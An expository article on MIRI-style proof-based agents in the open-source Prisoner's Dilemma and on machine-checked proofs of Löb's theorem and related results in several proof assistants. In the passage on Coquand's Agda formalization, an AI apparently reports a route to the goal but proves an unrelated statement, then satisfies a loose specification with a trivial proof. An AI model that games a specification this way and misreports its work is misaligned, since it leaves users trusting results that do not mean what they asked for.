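# How much of MIRI's work on proof-based agents has been machine-checked

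## Proof-based agents, and three ways to check a theorem about them

A proof-based agent is a program that decides what to do by looking for formal proofs about what another program will do. Much of the theory of such agents comes from researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, who worked on it between about 2012 and 2017. They studied when one reasoning program can rely on another, whether the other is an opponent whose code it can read or a successor it is about to build. People have checked the resulting theorems on paper, with ordinary programs, and recently with software that verifies every step.

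### The Prisoner's Dilemma between readable programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's number first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
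| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Standard game theory therefore predicts that both defect and get 0, though both would prefer the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

The prediction no longer holds if each player instead submits a program that reads the other's source code before picking C or D, because each program can then react to the other player's choice of program. The simplest counterexample is a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate with each other. It is also *unexploitable*, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described such a program in the 1980s, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's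 Dilemma* (2014).

CliqueBot compares the text of programs, not what they do. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) reports that Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory. The two programs embody the same policy but would defect against each other. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable source codes, but then the programmers of any two cooperating programs must have anticipated one another, and they, rather than their programs, must work out whom to trust.

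A more natural idea is to simulate the opponent by running its code on one's own source and seeing what it does. Between two naive simulators this never ends, because each run of one program starts a run of the other. If each program has a small probability of acting without simulating, the chain of simulations stops. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, reports that proponents of this approach consider it more robust than reasoning by proof, and less mind-bending. The MIRI researchers used proofs instead.

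FairBot, the basic example of a proof-based agent, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows what a bounded search for such a proof would look like as a program. The program runs through all strings up to a length limit in alphabetical order and passes each one to a checker, which reports whether it is a valid proof of the statement. The limit matters even in easy cases. Ten characters is too short for any proof that an unconditional defector defects, but a billion characters, about 200,000 pages by the paper's estimate, is enough. MIRI's 2014 papers mostly drop the limit and let an agent act on whether a proof of any length exists. When two FairBots of this kind meet, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Whether there is one depends on what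 a formal theory can prove about its own proofs.

### Proofs coded as numbers

The theory is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls the standard first-order system of arithmetic. Its axioms are a few elementary facts about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction: for every formula φ(x), if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Induction gives one axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can tell whether a given sentence is one of them. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check proofs too.

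None of these axioms refers to proofs. Gödel numbering brings proofs in by mechanically assigning a natural number to every symbol, formula and proof. Duclaux and colleagues, for example, code a pair of numbers x and y as (x + y)² + y, so 2 and 3 become 25 + 3 = 28. The pair can be recovered from 28 because the largest square that does not exceed it is 25, so x + y is 5. The remainder, 3, is y, so x is 2. Since a proof is a list, repeated pairing can code a whole proof as one number.

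One can therefore write "the number p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x" as a statement about p and x in the language of arithmetic. For a sentence φ, the arithmetic sentence □φ (read "box φ") means that some number p codes a proof of φ. Because □φ is itself a sentence of arithmetic, it can occur inside PA's own proofs, whereas PA ⊢ φ is a mathematician's claim, made from outside PA, that PA proves φ. The variant □_k φ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols.

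Programs also have codes, so arithmetic can be used to describe agents. Barasz and colleagues treat an agent X as a formula with one free variable. Replacing the variable with the code of Y gives the sentence X(Y), and X cooperates with Y if that sentence is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false. An agent such as FairBot also has to refer to itself, since its action depends on what the opponent does against FairBot. The diagonal lemma permits this. For any property C that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B such that PA proves B to be equivalent to "the code of B has property C".

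In the 1950s the logician Martin Löb isolated three facts about the box that carry most arguments of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them as follows, for any sentences φ and ψ:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Provability carries over from an implication and its premise to its conclusion.
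3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The step from "provable" to "provably provable" is itself a theorem of PA.

Logicians call these the derivability conditions. Together with the diagonal lemma they yield Löb's theorem:

*If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.*

Löb showed that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" (□φ → φ) only when it also proves φ, even though every statement of this form is true, since PA proves only true statements. When φ is a contradiction, written ⊥, the statement □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

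Löb's theorem both helps and hinders agents that act on proofs. If PA can verify that the agents' designs make them cooperate whenever there is a proof that they will, then such a proof exists and they cooperate. But an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove in general that whatever PA proves is true, which makes it hard to decide whether to trust a successor that also reasons in PA.

### Provability logic

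Arguments with boxes follow a few patterns, and a small formal system captures all of them. Logicians call it GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters standing for sentences, the ordinary connectives (and, or, not, implies), ⊥ and the box. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of the forms

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The last of these is Löb's theorem stated inside the logic. There are two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from A infer □A. The principle □A → □□A follows from the axioms and rules, so it is not listed separately. □A → A is left out because adding it for every A would make the system contradictory.

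In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is exactly the right logic for provability in PA. GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic and reading the box as provability in PA. This is useful because an algorithm can decide what GL proves, while no algorithm can decide in general what PA proves. The algorithm for GL uses Kripke models, which can be taken to be finite trees of points, with each letter true or false at each point. The formula □A is true at a point when A is true at every point further along the branches from there. The tip of a branch has no points after it, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when it is true at every point of every such tree.

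An agent whose choice is given by a formula of this kind, such as FairBot, is called a *modal agent*. A computer can work out what two modal agents do against each other by evaluating formulas on trees, without searching for proofs in PA. But the box of GL means "has a proof" of any length, so Solovay's theorem does not cover agents that must stop searching at some point.

### What it means to have checked a theorem

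The ordinary way to check a theorem is to have people read a paper proof, with or without formal refereeing. Each step can be as large as the author expects readers to accept. For example, the short proof that FairBot cooperates with itself begins "By inspection of FairBot", which stands for the claim that PA can verify how the program behaves once a certain proof exists. A logician would accept this claim, but the paper does not give the argument for it.

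The output of an unverified program may also support a theorem. Barasz and colleagues state that a program written by two of them checked their results, and LaVictoire and colleagues mention a Haskell program that calculates what two agents defined in provability logic do. A program like this, called a *GL solver*, will catch slips that a reader misses. However, its own code may contain mistakes, and it relies on the theorems that connect finite trees with PA, which have been proved only on paper. It also computes one match at a time, and no finite list of matches can establish that FairBot is unexploitable, since that is a claim about every possible opponent.

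The most demanding grade is a proof accepted by the kernel of a proof assistant. A proof assistant is software in which users state definitions and theorems in a formal language and build proofs that the machine checks down to the primitive rules. Examples are Lean, Isabelle, Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL4. Most of the software is there for convenience. In Lean, users write proofs with tactics, small programs that find steps automatically, and every tactic has to produce a complete proof in a minimal language. The kernel is a small part of the system that only checks those proofs, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes how users can also export the finished proofs and verify them separately, without trusting the rest of the system.

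On this basis Duclaux and colleagues, who used language models to write most of their 159,000 lines of Lean, argue that a proof's origin has no bearing on its validity. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, is more cautious and advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs like the work of someone who may be trying to exploit bugs in the system. For such proofs it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in isolation, compares its statement with a trusted copy, and can check it with several independently written kernels. Both positions are reasonable, since origin is irrelevant if the checking has no holes, and the manual's advice is for users who don't want to assume that.

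Lean also lets a user leave gaps. If the user writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean accepts the statement for the time being, so that work can continue elsewhere. Lean shows a warning there, but a theorem with a complete proof of its own still gets the editor's check marks even if it rests on a lemma that has no proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. For a finished proof, the list contains at most the three standard axioms of Lean's ordinary logic, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If it contains `sorryAx`, a proof is missing somewhere. Any other name, apart from those that mark computations run outside the kernel, is an axiom that someone added, and the theorem then holds only relative to that axiom.

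Those outside computations create borderline cases. Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, analyse tournament play in the Pokémon card game with 2,627 Lean theorems and report no `sorry` and no custom axioms. But their main results use `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on the output of compiled code, so readers have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, as Ramos and Soria say in their abstract. These results therefore fall between a program's output and a kernel-checked proof.

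An axiom listing does not show assumptions written into the theorem itself. An author who cannot prove some claim H can instead prove "if H, then T". The kernel rightly accepts this proof whether or not anyone can prove H, and the listing omits H because it is part of the theorem's statement. A kernel-checked result is *conditional* if it uses project-specific axioms or a hypothesis that stands in for a missing proof, and *unconditional* otherwise. The ordinary hypotheses of a theorem do not make it conditional.

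Proving what a conditional theorem assumes can be most of the work. Duclaux and colleagues first proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and a cooperation result that depends on it, in about 23,000 lines. Both results assumed, roughly, that whenever a sentence has a short proof, there is also a reasonably short proof that it has one. Proving that assumption took another 96,000 lines. The finished development contains no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's three.

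A person still has to read the definitions. A theorem about □_k means what its author says only if the formal definitions of □_k, PA, proof length and what it is for a program to play C are right. These definitions, with any added axioms, make up the *trusted base*. Duclaux and colleagues list ten of them, on top of an existing library of formal logic that they use as it stands. Ten definitions are far easier to read than 159,000 lines, and this is a large part of the method's benefit. The kernel can't check whether the definitions are right, because it compares a proof only with the formal statement and not with what the author meant. Levine imagines a mathematician whose AI tool returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the inequality she wanted.

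It takes very little for this to happen. Suppose someone enters the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma in Lean as natural numbers (`Nat`). Lean refuses a bare −1 there, so the author types `0 - 1`:

```lean
inductive Act | C | D

def payoff : Act → Act → Nat
  | .C, .C => 2
  | .C, .D => 0 - 1
  | .D, .C => 3
  | .D, .D => 0

theorem never_exploited (x y : Act) :
    payoff .D .D ≤ payoff x y := by
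  cases x <;> cases y <;> decide
```

The theorem appears to state that neither player does worse than under mutual defection, whatever the two of them choose. This is false in the real game, where a cooperator who meets a defector gets −1. The formal theorem is true because its payoffs are natural numbers, and Lean evaluates `0 - 1` in `Nat` as 0, so all four payoffs are at least 0. It has no `sorry`, no added axiom and no hidden hypothesis. The mistake is the use of `Nat` instead of `Int`, the type of the integers, and someone has to compare the definition of `payoff` with the game to find it.

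## Löb's theorem in proof assistants

Löb's theorem has machine-checked proofs in Isabelle, Rocq, Agda and Lean, but each proves a different statement. The Isabelle theorem is about a theory of finite sets, and the Agda theorem is about a small typed language built for the purpose. The Rocq theorem is about arithmetic but takes the hardest part as a hypothesis. Only the Lean theorem covers PA itself and leaves nothing unproved. The differences come from a few lines of the proof.

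### The proof

Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. To prove Löb's theorem, we must show that PA ⊢ φ. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis 2024) gives a proof close to the one Löb published in 1955. The proof starts from a sentence G equivalent to "if G is provable, then φ". Every line in the table is a theorem of PA, and "condition" means one of the three derivability conditions.

| | Theorem of PA | Reason |
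|---|---|---|
| 1 | G ↔ (□G → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(G → (□G → φ)) | line 1, condition 1 |
| 3 | □G → □(□G → φ) | line 2, condition 2 |
| 4 | □(□G → φ) → (□□G → □φ) | condition 2 |
| 5 | □G → (□□G → □φ) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □G → □□G | condition 3 |
| 7 | □G → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □G → φ | line 7 and the supposition |
| 9 | G | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □G | line 9, condition 1 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

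Lines 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11 are propositional logic. Given the diagonal lemma and the three conditions, each of the other lines is a single step too. *Löb's Theorem in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024), a talk from earlier in the same project, calls the argument from such assumptions mechanical and short, both in Coq and on paper. The long part is showing that an actual formula of arithmetic satisfies those assumptions.

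Line 1 requires a formula that describes substitution on codes, because G has to refer to its own code. Condition 1, used in lines 2 and 10, requires that PA can verify any given proof by computing with the proof's code. Condition 2, used in lines 3 and 4, is harder because it concerns arbitrary proofs. PA must prove that any code of a proof of φ → ψ and any code of a proof of φ combine into the code of a proof of ψ, which requires general facts about lists coded as numbers. Line 6 is the hardest because it uses condition 3, which requires the argument that established condition 1 outside PA to be carried out as a proof in PA.

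O'Connor's *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* (2005) gives a complete Coq proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, but he could not get the second theorem from it. A proof of the first theorem in PA would have been enough, because one can mechanically turn such a proof into a PA proof that PA proves the theorem. Since his proof was in Coq, he would still have had to formalize the derivability conditions.

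### Why the choice of box matters

The formula used for the box must do more than pick out the right theorems, and Löb's theorem grew out of this discovery. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Georg Kreisel replied the next year with two formulas for "provable", each of which PA proves of exactly the sentences that PA proves. Henkin's sentence is provable with one formula, but PA can neither prove nor refute it with the other. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is a sentence of the same kind, so the choice of formula also matters for agents.

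Bailitis explored a shortcut that fails for the same reason. Coq users can add an axiom called Church's thesis, whose arithmetical form states that for every function from numbers to numbers, some formula of PA represents it. The axiom gives a formula Pr such that PA proves φ if and only if PA proves Pr(φ), without the laborious coding of proofs. The diagonal lemma and Gödel's first theorem also follow. However, if the axiom supplies a formula S(x, y) for the function that adds one, PA proves S(5, 6) and the corresponding statement for every other particular number, but not necessarily "for all x, S(x, x + 1)". Conditions 2 and 3 require PA to prove statements about all proof codes at once. Bailitis used a construction of Andrzej Mostowski's to prove that the shortcut does not extend to Löb's theorem.

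### Isabelle: finite sets in place of numbers

Lawrence Paulson's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2013) is the first machine-assisted proof of the second incompleteness theorem. It is an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle developments. It proves the theorem for HF, the theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite, such as {∅, {∅}}. Paulson chose HF because it makes coding simpler. Pairs and lists can be built directly from sets, so he did not have to formalize multiplication or prime numbers inside the theory.

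A machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem does not automatically give one of Löb's theorem. Saul Kripke showed in the 1960s how to derive Löb's theorem from the incompleteness theorem. If T proves □φ → φ, then T + ¬φ proves that φ has no proof in T, which amounts to proving that T + ¬φ is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ. This derivation applies the incompleteness theorem to T + ¬φ, so a version proved only for T is not enough.

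Bailitis proved Löb's theorem directly, by applying the eleven-line argument to Paulson's formula for provability in HF, which already had the properties the argument needs. This took about 100 lines of Isabelle, 60 for the theorem and 40 for lemmas, according to *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, a talk by Bailitis, Kirst and Forster at the 2025 TYPES conference in Glasgow. The proof uses no added axioms, and Paulson's entry now includes it.

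This is an unconditional theorem: if HF proves "if φ is provable in HF, then φ", then HF proves φ. The theorem is about HF, not PA. Logicians know how to translate between the two and would transfer the result without much worry, but extending the kernel's guarantee to PA would require a checked version of the translation too.

### Rocq: arithmetic, with the conditions assumed

The same TYPES talk covers a 2,600-line development in Rocq. Its version of Löb's theorem is about first-order arithmetic and takes the three derivability conditions as hypotheses. The development also assumes Church's thesis as an axiom, which it uses to prove the diagonal lemma. This axiom is consistent with Rocq's underlying type theory, so adding it does not make everything provable. The kernel has certified only the short, eleven-line part of the proof.

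Bailitis extended PA with function symbols for list operations, defined a candidate provability predicate in the extended theory, and proved derivability conditions 1 and 2 for it. The proof of condition 2 took about 400 lines and was the most intricate in the development. His August 2024 thesis did not include a proof of condition 3, and Bailitis and colleagues still listed it as future work in June 2025.

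The hypotheses also don't determine what the box means. Bailitis points out that a formula true of every number satisfies all three conditions. Löb's theorem holds trivially for that formula. To know that the theorem is about provability, one also needs to know that the box holds only of sentences that have proofs.

### Lean: Peano arithmetic itself

The Lean library Foundation contains the theorem that the MIRI papers use. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, state it for every theory T in the language of arithmetic that meets two requirements. T must be at least as strong as IΣ₁, a weakened form of PA that restricts induction to formulas asserting that some number passes a simple bounded test. T's axioms must also be definable by a formula of low complexity. If such a T proves □σ → σ, where □ means provability in T, then T proves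 σ. The library also contains a proof that PA meets both requirements, so the theorem applies to PA. Saitou and Noguchi describe their main results as free of `sorry`.

They handled the hard lines without writing out derivations in arithmetic. A direct approach to condition 3 would have meant working with a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean, which they considered hardly practical. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a theory proves a sentence if the sentence is true in every structure that satisfies the theory's axioms. So they fixed an arbitrary structure satisfying IΣ₁, whose "numbers" may include infinitely large ones, and reasoned about it in ordinary Lean. They could use induction only for the formulas that IΣ₁ allows, and they automated much of the bookkeeping this requires.

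Saitou and Noguchi still had to code proofs as numbers, and they did it by reading numbers as finite sets. In this scheme, x is a member of y when the binary digit of y in position x is 1, counting from 0 on the right. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, with a 1 in positions 0, 1 and 3, so it codes the set {0, 1, 3}. This coding gives them, within arithmetic, the convenient sets that Paulson started with. But binary digits involve powers of 2, and the language of arithmetic has only addition and multiplication, so Saitou and Noguchi first had to define exponentiation and prove its basic properties in a weak theory.

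They prove the three conditions for the box. They also prove that the formula is true of a sentence's code exactly when T proves the sentence, which rules out the trivial box.

Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, shows how easily a formalization can go wrong at this point. He had Claude write some 50,000 lines of Agda, with no postulates, proving the second incompleteness theorem for a simple arithmetic that Alonzo Church devised. The first attempt followed a paper containing a false theorem. Claude reported another way to the goal, and Coquand was impressed until he noticed that the statement it had proved had very little to do with Gödel's. In the next attempt, the specification required the function that enumerates provable formulas to list all of them, but allowed it to list others too. If the list may contain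 0 = 1 even though the theory does not prove it, then a consistent theory obviously cannot prove that 0 = 1 is absent from the list. Claude produced a very simple proof, which Agda accepted. Coquand then repaired the specification, and the final theorem is the intended one.

The library's page, *Foundation*, also lists other results that bear on proof-based agents: both incompleteness theorems, Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and Solovay's theorem about GL. Saitou and Noguchi also prove a diagonal lemma for several sentences that refer to one another, as happens when two agents reason about each other. Other groups had already mechanized the completeness of GL for Kripke models and verified provers for GL. The link between finite trees and PA, on which every GL solver relies, therefore no longer rests on paper proofs alone.

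The authors say people wrote the code for both incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem without AI. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem was complete on 4 September 2024, and that of Solovay's theorem on 6 April 2025. Yet the TYPES talk in June 2025 described Paulson's proof of the second incompleteness theorem as the only mechanized one, and a year later Coquand could find no other published one. Claims in this field that a result has not been formalized may therefore be wrong.

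### Agda: a language that can quote itself

The development closest to MIRI is *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016). Fallenstein was a MIRI researcher and co-authored its papers on program equilibrium. *Löb's Theorem* treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type. It defines a much smaller language inside Agda by listing the language's types and the ways to build its terms. Only well-typed terms can be built, so a term of type X amounts to a proof of X in the small language. The box also forms a type, □X, whose terms are quoted terms of type X. Löb's theorem becomes a way to turn a term of type □X → X into a term of type X.

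The paper proves Löb's theorem three times, assuming less each time. The first version takes 12 lines and includes the theorem as a primitive construct of a small language. Since this version assumes the theorem, the paper claims only to have proved that adding the construct is consistent. It interprets every type and term of the language in Agda, so a contradiction in the language would be a contradiction in Agda. The interpretation still works when the language is extended, as long as each new construct can be interpreted without inspecting the others.

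The second version, of about a hundred lines, derives the theorem. The language now has a construct for types that refer to their own source code, which takes the place of the diagonal lemma in line 1. The language can quote a term (condition 1), apply one quoted term to another (condition 2) and quote something already quoted (condition 3). From there the Agda proof follows the eleven lines almost step for step. The paper only sketches a third version and leaves the details to the accompanying code. This version builds the self-referring type from simpler parts but still assumes a function that adds a level of quotation.

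The Agda theorem needs no postulates, but the steps that are laborious in arithmetic are primitive operations of the formalized language, which was designed to include them. In PA, one has to prove that the box behaves like quotation. The paper leaves the corresponding task in its own setting as future work, since it would require a full type theory that builds its syntax trees and quotation function from ordinary inductive types.

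In its main text, the paper also defines a general type of bots, programs that receive their own source code and their opponent's and return the proposition that they cooperate. It proves that DefectBot always defects and CooperateBot always cooperates. It defines FairBot in the same framework but leaves the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself "as an exercise for the reader".

An appendix then proves a FairBot theorem in a simpler language, where Löb's theorem is again a primitive construct. Let A and B be any two propositions. If the language proves □A → B and □B → A, then it proves both A and B. For A, the argument runs:

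- □A → □□A, by condition 3
- □□A → □B, by applying conditions 1 and 2 to □A → B
- □B → A, by assumption

Together these give □A → A, and Löb's theorem then gives A. The proof of B is the same with A and B swapped. If A means "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B means "the second cooperates with the first", the two assumptions are that each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.

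A machine-checked proof of FairBot-style cooperation has existed since 2016. It covers the modal core of the argument but omits the agents. The appendix's language, according to the paper, cannot express a general type of bots, so no program in it reads an opponent's code. The theorem also does not mention Peano arithmetic. A person has to supply the step from FairBot's definition to the two assumptions.

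### Payor's lemma

A later idea from James Payor avoids the diagonal sentence G and condition 3, the two ingredients that take the most work.

*If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.*

The proof has five lines, each again a theorem of PA:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the hypothesis
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by condition 1
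5. x, from line 4 and the hypothesis

The lemma's hypothesis is stronger than that of Löb's theorem, so the lemma cannot simply replace the theorem. When FairBot plays against itself, PA can verify □x → x, but this is not enough to apply the lemma. Using the lemma requires different agents. It works for an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves "if it is provable that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Against a copy of itself, this agent's cooperation x is equivalent to □(□x → x), so by the lemma both cooperate. The same argument works for a group in which each member cooperates if PA proves □E → E, where E is the sentence that everyone cooperates. PA then proves □(□E → E) → E, and hence E.

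Oddly, the group rule would also make a member cooperate if it found a proof that E is unprovable, because □E → E is vacuously true when □E is false. This never happens with unlimited proof search, since PA, if consistent, cannot prove any sentence unprovable. That guarantee does not hold for agents with limited search, because PA can prove that a sentence has no proof of at most k symbols.

The proof that the two-player agent can't be exploited also uses condition 3. Let A mean that the agent cooperates and B that its opponent does, so that A is equivalent to □(□A → B). Condition 3, with the other two, gives A → □A, and applying it again gives A → □□A. By condition 2, A also implies □□A → □B. Together these give A → □B, so the agent cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does. Since PA proves only true statements, the opponent then cooperates too. The lemma therefore simplifies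 the proof of cooperation but leaves the proof that the agent can't be exploited about as hard as before.

*Payor's Lemma*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong last edited in May 2026, prefers the lemma to Löb's theorem in cooperation arguments because it is simpler and may have a version for probabilities, where Löb's theorem breaks down. Agents could then cooperate because they are fairly sure about each other, without needing a proof. The page presents this as a hope, though it lists a November 2023 post that, according to its title, gives a probabilistic logic in which the lemma holds.

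No formalization of Payor's lemma was found as of December 2026. Writing one in Foundation should be a small job, since the library already has derivability conditions 1 and 2 for PA and the lemma's five-line proof uses no other properties of the box.

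## FairBot and PrudentBot with unlimited proof search

The 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, which grew out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, uses Löb's theorem to work out how FairBot and related agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma when they can search through proofs of any length. The paper gives short proofs of its theorems, and its GL solver computes the outcomes of single matches. A Lean library from 2026 mechanizes the agents.

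### FairBot

With X(Y) again standing for the sentence that X cooperates with Y, FairBot (FB) is a formula for which PA proves, for every opponent X,

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The paper's first theorem is that PA ⊢ FB(FB). Vladimir Slepnev proved it earlier in an unpublished draft. When the opponent is FairBot itself, the definition becomes FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB). The right-to-left direction, □FB(FB) → FB(FB), is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so PA proves FB(FB).

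This proof relies on both players being the same agent, which the authors call a tidy logical accident, so they give a second proof for two FairBots that different people might have written. Like the Agda theorem about FairBot-style cooperation, the second proof starts from □A → B and □B → A, where A means that the first FairBot cooperates with the second and B means that the second cooperates with the first. But it applies Löb's theorem to the conjunction A ∧ B. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each sentence, and those two proofs make both agents cooperate. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B.

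The two programs can use different programming languages, different codings of proofs, and even different formal systems, provided that both systems extend a common one that is strong enough for the argument. The paper's example is a FairBot that reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, playing one that reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both extend PA, so the agents cooperate.

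FairBot cooperates with itself because a proof of FB(FB) exists, whether or not everything PA proves is true. The paper's other claim about FairBot, that no opponent can exploit it, does need an assumption about PA. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and this protects FairBot only if what PA proves is true. Barasz and colleagues therefore assume that PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true sentences. Levine makes the slightly weaker assumption that PA proves only true statements about the outputs of the programs in question.

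Consistency would not be enough in general. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem so is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. But a FairBot that reasons in this system can be exploited by an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. FairBot can prove from the false axiom that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. PA proves no contradiction, so the opponent defects.

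If the opponent is a program that halts, however, consistency is enough. PA can verify a finished computation step by step, so if the opponent defects, PA proves that it does and, if consistent, can't also prove that it cooperates. When Barasz and colleagues announced the paper online, they described a FairBot that looks only for proofs below a fixed length, and for that version they assumed only consistency.

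### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the agent that always cooperates. With the payoffs given earlier, it gets 2 but could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault because almost anything that does not predict one's behavior can act as a CooperateBot. In their deliberately silly example, a cold virus has "cooperated" with its host by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would infect friends to repay it. They accept that things would be different if the virus could predict its host's behavior or if the host cared about viruses. If the host cared, the payoffs would no longer be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

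PrudentBot (PB) is their remedy. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and a stronger system, PA+1, proves that X defects against DefectBot (DB), the agent that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PA+2 also has the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+1 proves a sentence φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, so the box for PA is enough to write the definition:

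PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

CooperateBot fails the check against DefectBot because it cooperates with DefectBot too. FairBot passes, but only in the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. The check therefore requires a proof that this search fails, and as Duclaux and colleagues explain, PA can't provide one. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so proving that no proof of the opposite exists would amount to proving its own consistency.

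The paper proves that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only after PA has proved that the opponent cooperates. This doesn't depend on the check against DefectBot, so one can run that check in a much stronger system, such as PA+10, without making PrudentBot less safe. PrudentBot will then cooperate with more opponents.

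### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues define as follows. An agent X is a *modal agent* if there are a formula φ of provability logic and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z,

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Every letter in φ must appear inside a box. The agent can therefore act on what PA proves about its opponent, but not directly on what the opponent does. One agent is "simpler" than another if it has a lower *rank*. An agent has rank 0 if its formula refers only to what the opponent does against the agent itself, as FairBot's does. CooperateBot and DefectBot also have rank 0, because their formulas are constant. PrudentBot has rank 1, because it also considers the opponent's play against DefectBot. Ranks prevent two agents from being defined in terms of each other.

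A modal agent treats two opponents the same way whenever PA proves that they behave identically against every opponent. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, because it defects against a rewritten copy of itself.

No agent of rank 0 can both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does. Suppose X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that this is provable, so it proves that FairBot cooperates with X. It also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. The formula for X refers only to whether the opponent cooperates with X, and PA proves that both opponents do, so X must cooperate with CooperateBot too. To treat the two differently, an agent has to consider how they behave toward some third agent.

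### How the solver computes a match

The paper's GL solver is a Haskell program by Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, available on GitHub as klao/provability. It helped the group find PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues report that before they had the program, their best candidate was an agent called Masquerade, which didn't cooperate with the original FairBot.

The method has three steps.

A game between two agents can be written as a set of equations. Each sentence whose truth matters gets a letter and a defining formula. These sentences describe what each player does against the other, and what each does against the simpler agents in the other's definition. For two FairBots, the equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

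The equations can be evaluated world by world. Because the agents' definitions fully specify a match, the finite trees that decide GL reduce to a single chain of points, or *worlds*, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sentence □A is true at world n if A is true at every world with a smaller number, so every boxed sentence is true at world 0, which has no worlds before it. Since every letter on the right-hand side of an equation is inside a box, the values of the boxes at world 0 determine the value of every letter there, which determines the value of every box at world 1, and so on. The equations therefore have exactly one solution.

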